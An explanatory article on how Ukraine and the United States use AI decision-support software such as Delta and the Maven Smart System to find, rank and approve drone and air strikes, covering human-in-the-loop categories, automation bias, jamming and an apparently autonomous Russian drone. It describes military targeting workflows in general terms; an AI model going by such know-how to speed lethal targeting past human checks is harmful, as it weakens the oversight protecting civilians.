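# AI command centres and the human supervision of drone strikes

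## What is an AI command centre?

An AI command centre is a military headquarters or command post where software combines battlefield data, such as drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted phone messages, and recommends actions to the people who direct strikes. The software sorts the data, marks possible targets and may suggest a weapon for each. A person then approves or rejects the strike. Ukraine and the United States both work this way. Drones, or uncrewed aircraft, supply much of the video and carry out many of the attacks. Ukraine alone makes or buys more than five million a year, according to Military Times' *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026).

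Armed forces adopt the software because their sensors now produce more data than analysts can read. Much of the controversy is about whether the person who approves each strike is judging it or just signing off whatever appears on the screen.

### The room, the software and the government office

People use "AI command centre" loosely to mean the room where someone approves strikes, the software used in that room, or a government office that develops such software and may never approve a strike.

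Command and control is NATO's term for the work done in an AI command centre. It covers commanders' authority to direct and coordinate forces and to put orders into effect. Trabucco and Larsen (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* that even with AI support, a commander still weighs the information and authorises the attack, often alongside a targeting board or "strike cell", and human lawyers still review the attack's legality. The centre may be the command post of a single unit or a headquarters planning a major operation. The supervisor is the person there who approves, rejects or halts a strike, whatever their rank.

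The software has no authority to give orders. Ukraine's main system is Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield. In early 2026 Delta gained Mission Control. Drone crews use it to enter their drone type, launch point, route and task, so that commanders can see what is working. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir.

An "AI centre" can also be an office that develops or buys military technology. Ukraine's defence ministry launched one, the Defense AI Center "A1", in March 2026. UNN's *Drones, Middle Strike, Deep Strike and beyond* lists its main tasks as analysing combat data, forecasting enemy actions, developing autonomous systems and building new management tools. The list does not include approving strikes. The centre does work on AI for targeting, and its staff said in LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) (roughly, "The question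 is not how to reach 100% autonomy") that they favour keeping a human in the loop. The Pentagon has a comparable office for unmanned systems, which National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes as a small organisation for strategy, funding and acquisition. The Pentagon is also planning a new military command for autonomous warfare, which was still only a concept in October 2026. News that a country has opened an "AI centre" therefore may not show who approves its strikes.

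### One strike in six steps

The kill chain is soldiers' name for the sequence of finding a target, striking it and assessing the result. Different armed forces divide it into different steps. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses four phases. Blanchard and Bruun, who wrote it, warn that in practice these overlap and run backwards as well as forwards. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, has six steps: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. The story is fiction, but Airwars states that advanced militaries already use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

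The process begins with data collection, as when an army watches a town across the border. Algorithms scan satellite pictures for changes, and in a month they flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The result is a list of places where something looks unusual. That list depends on decisions people made earlier about which town to watch and which changes the system should treat as suspicious or ignore.

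Surveillance then concentrates on the community centre. The army has drawn a geofence, a virtual boundary, around the site, and software logs every phone that crosses it. An alert shows that a SIM card has entered. Shortly afterwards the phone sends a text, which the software intercepts and translates. The translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift can see the original message but doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst must decide whether to rely on the machine translation, and chooses to do so, which triggers an emergency procedure.

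Identification means putting a name and a status to the phone. Registration records link it to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and it classes everyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating because the threat appears imminent. The file contains some social media posts, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, and three camera sightings near a major base. It also records that about 30% of Christo's Facebook connections are enemy soldiers. All of this would fit either a fighter or a soldier's brother who drives past the base on the way to work. The analyst confirms the rating without reading the rest of the file.

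The next step is selection, the choice of whether to make this man and this place a target. Command sends a surveillance drone. Its software labels three trucks, large boxes or crates, and four people whom it classifies by size and gait as "military-aged males". The analyst infers that the crates hold material connected with recent attacks and urges a strike before the convoy leaves. Software can do more at this stage, such as ranking the target against others or indicating which weapon is available and suitable. The commander has to decide whether the target is lawful and whether to attack it.

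If the commander agrees and an armed drone takes off, software can keep updating the target's position during the strike. The supervisor must still decide whether to call the drone off, for example if a child walks into view. In the assessment afterwards, software can compare images from before and after the strike to estimate the damage. People decide whether the strike worked, whether to order another, and whether the dead were the people described in the file.

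Airwars wrote its story to show how things go wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often they do. It is more useful for showing where the machine's outputs enter the process. When the commander looks at the case, the file rests on a translation that nobody has checked and a score that one analyst confirmed in three minutes. The time limit also matters a good deal. Trabucco and Larsen distinguish deliberate targeting, in which planners prepare and approve targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, in which a target appears unexpectedly and the staff may have to act on incomplete information. Christo's case is dynamic; if the strike on the building had been deliberate, the staff could have waited for the translator.

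### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much a weapon depends on a person. The US versions come from a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, they are based mainly on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is.

With a human in the loop, no strike proceeds until a person approves it. In the simplest case, the pilot of a remotely operated drone sees a truck on the video feed and flies the drone into it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* defines the American category slightly more broadly, as any weapon that engages only targets a human operator has selected, including "fire and forget" weapons. Under this definition, a drone that steers itself for the last kilometre towards a truck its pilot has marked still has a human in the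 loop.

With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. For example, a drone might patrol a road, pick out an armoured vehicle and begin its dive while an operator watches, ready to abort. If the operator is distracted, the strike goes ahead, whereas a drone that needed approval would not strike.

With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input after activation. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* describes a probable example, citing the New York Times. According to Ukrainian investigators, a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 carried a small AI computer and no radio antenna, and chose its final target itself. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but if they are right about the antenna, no command centre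 could have controlled or recalled the drone after launch.

A single weapon can move between these categories. Trabucco and Larsen mention the Ukrainian Saker Scout, a drone with a fully autonomous mode that its crews have reportedly used in combat. The American Patriot, an air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the operator must engage the target and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system does. Classifying a weapon therefore requires knowing the mode it is set to and the crew's orders, as well as the model.

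### Why decision support is not an autonomous weapon

The software in a command centre is a decision-support system, defined in an ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) publication as a computerised tool whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. A recommendation is a target, priority, weapon match or course of action that the software proposes for approval. Some systems only filter and flag information, without making recommendations.

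Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in what happens after an error. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a civilian wrongly marked as a threat. An autonomous weapon that makes this mistake attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system displays a wrong entry on a screen, which leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Decision support can also cover more of the process, from drawing up target lists to reporting damage, while an autonomous weapon operates during the attack itself. Anthropic's large AI model Claude provided decision support during the 2026 war with Iran, running inside Maven and helping to generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found no public indication that the Pentagon uses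 Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

The law draws a similar line, though less neatly. States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over the term in the United States as well. Most definitions still require the weapon to select and attack targets without human intervention, which excludes a system that waits for a person's approval. International talks also focus on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a UN weapons conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States must also review new weapons for legality under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the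 Geneva Conventions. That duty plainly covers autonomous weapons, but states and scholars have not settled whether it covers decision support. The ICRC is clear that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must obey the laws of war.

The software still influences the supervisor's decisions, because the way it ranks targets affects which ones the supervisor looks at. In the Airwars story, someone had set the cut-off for membership of the enemy army at seven. If they had set it at eight, the program would not have classed Christo as a soldier and the analyst would have had no rating to confirm. They chose the cut-off long before the strike, probably without ever having heard of Christo, and the commander may not know that anyone chose it. A supervisor can reject a bad recommendation but will find it harder to notice what the software has filtered out, such as signs of civilians in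 a building.

Speed and automation bias add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it doesn't flag, even when contrary evidence is available. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias together can turn a decision-support system into what is effectively an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it suggests.

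Some analysts would drop the distinction altogether. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the AI-enabled kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal is timely because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. But the software CSIS has in mind selects targets and decides when and what to strike, so it would come close to meeting the existing definition anyway if it were connected to a drone. The harder case is software that formally leaves the decision to a person who has no time to make it. Redefining the weapon doesn't help much there, because what matters is how the person spends those three minutes.

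### Two meanings of "expanding supervision"

Supporters of these systems often expect AI to expand human supervision, which can mean that each supervisor covers more strikes or that each strike gets more checking. Because supervisors' time is limited, doing more of one leaves less time for the other.

If a headquarters needs thirty minutes to review a target and software does twenty minutes of that work, the commander can send the same supervisor three times as many targets, at ten minutes each. Or the commander can keep the number of targets the same and use the spare twenty minutes to find a translator, pull older video or ask another unit what it knows about the building. Both count as expanded supervision, but only the second makes someone more likely to catch a mistake about Christo.

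The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran, including 1,000 on the first day, according to Central Command figures in NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. These figures cover the whole campaign, not only drone strikes. At three minutes per target, reviewing the first day's list would take 50 hours, which seven people could finish in an eight-hour shift. At thirty minutes per target, it would take 500 hours and 63 people. Planners probably chose many of the targets well in advance, so these calculations illustrate the trade-off rather than estimate what happened.

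Software can also do some of the checking. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes warning systems that look for passing civilians and for the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, and that can pause an engagement when they detect either. Such a tool adds a check to each strike, but if a headquarters treats it as a reason to double every supervisor's caseload, each strike gets half as much human attention.

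## How does Ukraine direct and watch its drone strikes?

Soldiers in command posts and drone crews decide on Ukraine's strikes. The defence ministry builds and supplies much of the software they use. Pilots still fly most of the drones, so someone normally watches a strike through the drone's camera while someone else watches from headquarters. Jamming can cut the video feed, and a few newer drones fly without a pilot.

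### Who builds the software and who approves the strikes

The defence ministry's AI centre, A1, develops software. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, was previously chief AI officer at the digital ministry, according to 24 Канал's *Міноборони робить ставку на ШІ у війні* (roughly, "The defence ministry bets on AI in war"). In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), the English version of the interview cited earlier, Tsvok describes an in-house team of programmers and a research division, and says military units test their products. The ministry also lists "deployment" among the centre's jobs in *Defense AI Center "A1"*, which means getting software to soldiers, not choosing targets.

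A separate team looks after Delta, the shared battlefield map, and collects and organises the large combat datasets that other developers need. Delta combines the war's accumulated drone video with other battlefield data (AFP, *Europe 'seriously lagging' on military AI*, 2026), and soldiers can follow the fighting on it from a phone.

The American company Palantir, which also built the Maven system, supplies some of the software that the Ukrainian military uses to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Such software addresses a serious problem. Information is spread across dozens of systems that often can't share it quickly, and commanders can wait hours or days before they can act.

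Ukraine directs some of its drone strikes from the underground command post of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch devoted to drones. Reporters from the news agency AP saw dozens of screens there, showing live footage from the front alongside the data that staff use to make decisions. The staff work around the clock. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, was running a campaign against Russian forces in occupied Crimea. He said the force had first destroyed more than 300 air-defence assets, including radars and missile launchers, to open a "window" through which drones could fly. So the command post plans and carries out sequences of strikes, as well as passing on requests from the front. AP does not identify which officer approves each strike.

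Smaller units have simpler tools. Hryfon Zakhid is a mobile app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet, in real time and without using the radio, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*. Although the operator makes the assignments, the app can still change how supervision works, because someone who used to call each crew in turn can now send out several targets in the time one conversation took.

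### A strike as the command post sees it

A reconnaissance drone circles over a truck parked under trees a few kilometres behind Russian lines and sends video to the command post. Software now does much of the searching there, marking anything that looks like enemy equipment or a position. The ministry estimates that this saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend looking for signs of the enemy in photos and video, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* puts the time to detect a piece of Russian hardware at 2.2 seconds. Both figures measure speed, not accuracy, and a person still has to decide whether the marked object is a Russian truck.

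An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* described cases in which software classed a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died. The people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine, which the interviewee put down to safety more than ethics. The anecdote has no date or unit attached. A command post is well placed to catch this kind of error because its staff should know roughly where their own soldiers are, although they have no equivalent list of where civilians are.

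If the officer in charge decides to attack the truck, they then find a crew, and might use Hryfon Zakhid or Delta's Mission Control to do so. The crew launches the drone, and the pilot steers it towards the truck using video from its camera.

The ministry says the final decision on a strike "remains with a human" but does not specify which human. On a piloted strike, it could be the officer who decides that a truck is worth attacking or the pilot who flies the drone to it. The drone arrives some minutes later with a camera much closer to the ground, and the pilot may see that the truck is an ambulance or that it has gone. Whether the pilot can then turn away or has to ask first presumably depends on the unit's orders. Either way, the pilot's view is a real check on the officer's because it comes from a different camera at a later time. A later section covers what neither camera can show.

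AI can also guide the drone on its final approach. With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and a computer on the drone keeps the camera fixed on it and steers the rest of the way. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until now this has been the only stage where either side has used machine vision at scale in attack drones.

### Confirming the hit

An exploding drone destroys its camera, so its video stops at impact. To find out what happened to a targeted truck, the command post needs another view, usually from the reconnaissance drone that found it. Damage is easy to confirm if the truck is burning. If the explosion was in the trees beside it, someone has to judge from above, perhaps through smoke, whether the truck can still drive. Tsvok says AI now helps with damage assessment too.

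As digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov introduced a bonus scheme, usually called ePoints, in which units submit video of their hits, earn points for the ones that reviewers accept, and spend the points on drones and other equipment. The scheme gives headquarters a larger filmed record of strikes than most armies have had. But it also gives crews an incentive to claim a doubtful hit, to claim a vehicle that a neighbouring crew had already disabled, or to hit a wreck again. Reviewers can reject a clip that shows no hit, but they will find it harder to tell what happened before the clip begins.

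There is little evidence that crews exaggerate, and it is unclear how often they do. A less obvious effect seems at least as important for supervision. A pilot who turns away from a doubtful target has no hit to submit, even though a human is kept in the loop to make that kind of decision.

Claims about whole campaigns are even harder to check. Brovdi told AP that Russia had launched only five missiles from Crimea across four recent large barrages, and he attributed this to the destruction of Russian air defences there. AP could not independently verify his account. Video of a burning radar wouldn't show why Russia fired fewer missiles afterwards.

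### Tsvok's single operating system

Tsvok wants to join these separate tools into a single operating system, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). It would use data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. For a small unit, it might suggest which crew should attack the truck. For a senior commander, it could work out which chain of Russian targets matters most, an example Tsvok gave LB.ua. Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues.

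A1 is developing SPECTR, a platform that looks for patterns in combat data, predicts what the enemy may do and recommends plans to headquarters staff. Several combat units are testing it, according to UNN's *It will predict the enemy's actions*. SPECTR is meant to run inside the systems the military already uses.

Connecting the systems would change how far a mistake can spread. If software in a single command post wrongly labels farm vehicles as military trucks, the error might lead to a mistaken strike. In a connected system, the same label could also feed a forecast that Russia is massing forces nearby, which could then feed a recommendation to send more drones there. The general who approves that recommendation may never see the original video. But a connected system would also let a second unit with a better view correct the label for everyone. Whether connecting the systems does more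 to spread errors or to correct them depends a lot on whether people can trace a recommendation back to the images behind it.

Tsvok also thinks AI could eventually work faster than the people supervising it, who would then slow decisions down. "Then the question arises: how do we keep up," Tsvok asked Reuters, referring to the decisions that autonomous systems propose. Part of the difficulty is the limit on one person's attention, discussed below. But a slow human is a problem only when a decision is urgent, and many decisions, such as whether to strike a fuel depot, can wait an hour.

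Ukraine's stated principle for now is to keep a human in the loop, and Tsvok defends it on practical grounds. Tsvok told LB.ua that a gun turret could fire by itself if the enemy were coming from a known direction and the army were certain no friendly forces were in the area, but that the risk would need managing if civilians might be present. The principle therefore rests on judgements about risk in particular places, which can change as the software improves or as Ukraine runs short of soldiers.

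Tsvok would judge AI by whether it shortens the kill chain and makes strikes more accurate, with the goal of eliminating 50,000 Russian personnel a month. A supervisor who spends five minutes checking a target makes the kill chain five minutes longer. These measures would reflect the benefit of that check only if "accuracy" counts strikes on the wrong target as well as drones that missed. When Tsvok spoke to LB.ua, A1 and the units were still working out how to measure any of this.

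One critic of the principle, Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh, calls it "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* He says operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, and imagines an operator who overrules the AI, turns out to be right, and gains nothing by it. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it isn't an observation of Ukrainian crews. In the case of the misclassified soldier, people did notice the machine's error.

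### What changed when Fedorov left

Fedorov, who had become defence minister in January 2026, launched A1 and helped develop Delta. President Zelensky dismissed him that July. A lawmaker from the president's party blamed clashes with old-school generals and controversial conscription reforms, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). Fedorov confirmed that he was in conflict with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, according to TVN24's *Zmiany w rządzie Ukrainy* (roughly, "Changes in Ukraine's government"). Yevhenii Khmara, who had headed Ukraine's security service, replaced Fedorov as minister. Fedorov is now setting up a defence company whose investors include Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

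The AI work has continued since the change of minister. Tsvok stayed in charge of A1 and kept promoting SPECTR, and in August the ministry repeated that a human makes the final decision on a strike.

The way the ministry chooses technology has changed more. Khmara is creating six specialised technology centres. UNN's *The Ministry of Defence is creating six defense technology centers* reports that the General Staff says what the military needs, and the centres oversee the introduction of products that are ready to use. Fedorov had announced a similar network in March, but this arrangement may give the generals more influence. The six areas include unmanned systems, air defence and deep strikes, but not AI, and it's unclear what this means for A1. Like A1, the centres deal with equipment, and the reform leaves the decision to strike in the command posts.

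### When jamming cuts the link

A pilot's radio link carries video from the drone and steering commands back to it. A jammer blocks both with radio noise. A drone with no guidance of its own will then probably miss or crash, which makes onboard guidance attractive. Many newer systems become more autonomous when jammed and keep tracking the target, AP reported in an interview with Tsvok.

Suppose the pilot marks the truck from a kilometre away and the link then fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs 36 seconds to reach it. In that time a family car could pull up alongside. The pilot can't see the car, call off the attack, or tell whether the guidance has switched from the truck to the car. Staff at the command post may still have a picture from the reconnaissance drone, if the jammer hasn't blocked that as well, but they can't stop the attack either.

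Under the American definition, this strike would still have a human in the loop, but for its last 36 seconds it is supervised less than a strike with a human *on* the loop. The command post also loses the attacking drone's final pictures, which would have been the best evidence of what it was flying at.

Some drones keep the link by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't block, but they can fly no further than the cable reaches. For longer distances, Ukraine uses Starlink satellite internet. Brovdi told AP that wherever Starlink reaches in Crimea, his forces can destroy even a heavily defended target with an average of three drones. He also said that Russia was installing enough jammers to degrade the connection somewhat. If that happens, Ukraine will have to choose between striking less often in the affected areas and letting more drones complete their strikes unwatched.

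### The Molniya at the petrol station

The Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no link to a human operator. This account comes from a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which draws on what Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators said about the wreckage.

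According to them, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the drone chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise.

Ukrainian officials said that the drone was one of about six flying together and that none of them was sending radio signals. The radio silence and the missing antenna suggest that nobody was steering, but they would also fit a simpler drone flying to fixed coordinates. The small Nvidia computer on board, a Jetson Orin, could run image recognition, but its presence does not prove that it was used for that. The code is stronger evidence for the claim that the drone picked its own target. Officials said that the computer was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the types of object it had been trained to attack.

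Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Times reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The interpretation of the code comes from the Ukrainians themselves. Still, the account is specific, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack.

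TechRadar's article gives conflicting accounts of what the drone decided, first reporting that it chose its own final target and later that it only locked on after an operator had picked one. In Kramer's account, people chose the petrol station and the software chose the object to hit there. The people therefore chose only the place, and they did so before launch, without knowing who would be standing there.

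The drone that killed three people failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, so the software doesn't seem to have targeted them. It isn't clear that a human pilot would have prevented the deaths. A pilot with a working video link might have flown over the building, or seen the people and turned away. But local air-defence officials say that Russia was deliberately aiming at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks in these tests, and a supervisor who wants to hit a petrol station would do little to protect the people there.

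Fedorov told the Times that Ukraine had also tried a fully autonomous system, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The only evidence for an earlier case is the account that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, gave to *New Scientist*, as retold by UNITED24 Media. He said that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators had to send other drones afterwards to find out what had happened, and those showed that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

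UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The tests in Crimea seem to conflict with the ban unless someone granted an exception. Ukraine normally appears to keep a human in the loop for drone strikes, with exceptions where commanders think the risk to civilians and their own troops is low.

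### Russia's drone control centres

Much less is known about how Russia supervises its strikes. In November 2026 Ukraine said it had attacked four Russian drone control centres, in Berdiansk, near Oleshky, in the Donetsk region and in Russia's Bryansk region. According to Ukraine, as reported by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, the Berdiansk centre was the most valuable of the four and was used by Rubicon, a Russian drone unit. Ukraine accuses the unit of organising attacks on civilians near the front. No one has independently assessed the damage.

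Crews at such centres fly drones remotely by camera, and an enemy can track their radio signals, which makes the centres targets. Ukrainian pilots face the same danger. This danger, like jamming, gives both armies a reason to want drones that don't need a radio link.

It isn't clear whether software recommends targets to the people in these Russian centres. In April, a senior Ukrainian air-defence commander expressed concern to Reuters about Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could make each attack much quicker to prepare. That is an opponent's assessment of Russian planning, and it doesn't cover who approves a strike or how closely they check it first.

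## How does the United States choose and approve targets with Maven?

The American military uses one program, the Maven Smart System, for much of what Ukraine does with several, from marking possible targets on a map to passing on the order to strike. Commanders insist that a person makes every final decision.

### From drone video to targeting software

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone video with software. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded much more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Satellites have the same problem. In 2022 an executive at the imaging company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Cameron Stanley, who used to lead Project Maven and is now the Pentagon's chief digital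 and AI officer, gave another reason to use software. He said in a demonstration that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

The early software found and labelled objects such as vehicles, so analysts knew where to look. Google helped develop it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. "Maven" can still mean the whole Pentagon programme, including the models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform soldiers use, and it draws on those models and many other sources. In reports about the Iran war, "Maven" usually means the platform.

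Much of the platform's benefit lies in the routine work of gathering data. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Some of the data came as printouts from terminals in different places.

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. But a wrong target in an exercise harms nobody, and the comparison does not show how much checking the additional staff in 2003 did.

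A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Many of these users presumably never approve a strike, such as those at Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

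### When the Pentagon formally adopted it

In a memo of March 9, 2026, which DefenseScoop obtained, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Oversight was to move from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to Stanley's office. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline.

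Some accounts instead give 2023, when Project Maven became a program of record at the geospatial agency, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg's order concerns the platform.

Feinberg signed it in the second week of the war with Iran. Later that month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used the system. Each command runs American operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or a field, such as space. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that the armed services had no formalised training for Maven because it was not yet a program of record. Staff were therefore using the software in a major war without standard training.

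### From a yellow box to a strike order

A satellite photo of a missile launcher beside a warehouse would enter Maven along with drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was already using 179 in 2024.

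Computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The box marks only a possible target, and an analyst is responsible for checking it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. In Stanley's demonstration, three mouse clicks turned an object on the screen into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow, in effect the staff's queue of targets.

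The launcher now appears on a shared map. An analyst who wants to check it against another source can open radar data or an intercepted message about the same spot without changing programs. This makes checking easier if another source exists and the analyst has time to look at it.

Someone also has to decide whether the launcher matters more than the other targets in the queue. This step is poorly documented. Palantir lists "target management" among Maven's basic functions, but CSIS does not explain how the software would rank targets. Staff would normally start from the commander's priorities, so a launcher preparing to fire would come before an empty barracks.

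Much more is public about how Maven matches weapons to targets. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes aircraft and munitions for each target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For the launcher, it might propose a jet eleven minutes away or an armed drone already overhead.

Before a planned attack, American forces are also supposed to estimate how many civilians it could hurt. The estimate depends on the weapon, the building and the time of day. Maven can show civilian populations and no-strike zones on the same map as the target, but the warehouse will have a blue outline only if someone has found out what is inside and recorded it. The estimate needs people as well as software, and officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) said the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection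 staff. A later section covers the school, which was in the town of Minab.

Approval is the last step before the attack. In the public demonstrations, one user selects the target, picks the aircraft, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. In a real headquarters, different people usually do these jobs, and only a commander with the authority to do so can order the strike. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to the Reuters story *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, published by Newsmax (2026). A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI is not running the war, although people who watched Stanley's video immediately concluded that it was.

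The same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving each target from one to the next. Stanley presents the change as a gain in speed, which it clearly is. But each transfer also gave another person a reason to look at the target, and a headquarters that wants to keep those extra looks now has to schedule them.

### What language models added

Maven uses computer vision to find objects in pictures. Palantir has also added large language models, the mainly text-based AI behind chatbots, through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An analyst could ask in ordinary English which launchers have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and can help analysts interpret an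 enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe tools for analysing uploaded files and building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next.

These tools have used Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, where Maven runs. Defense One (2026) objects to descriptions of a "Claude-based system" at Central Command, because Claude is one part of a larger platform. The yellow boxes, for instance, come from the vision models. An analyst can check a box against the image beneath it, but has to open at least some of the original reports to check Claude's summary of forty intelligence reports.

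Claude may not stay in Maven. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven.

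Public figures for the gain in speed are hard to reconcile. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency also described a fivefold increase, but in Manson's book, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, put the output at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would be 24,000 a day. Whitworth was probably counting raw suggestions, while Manson was probably counting targets that had gone further through the process. Neither figure measures how many of the suggestions were right.

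### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

Central Command (CENTCOM) began its attack on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. The target count was more than 1,000 on the first day and about 6,000 after 13 days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets by April 6. The White House was still giving that total on April 8, the week a ceasefire paused major combat. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day over 38 days.

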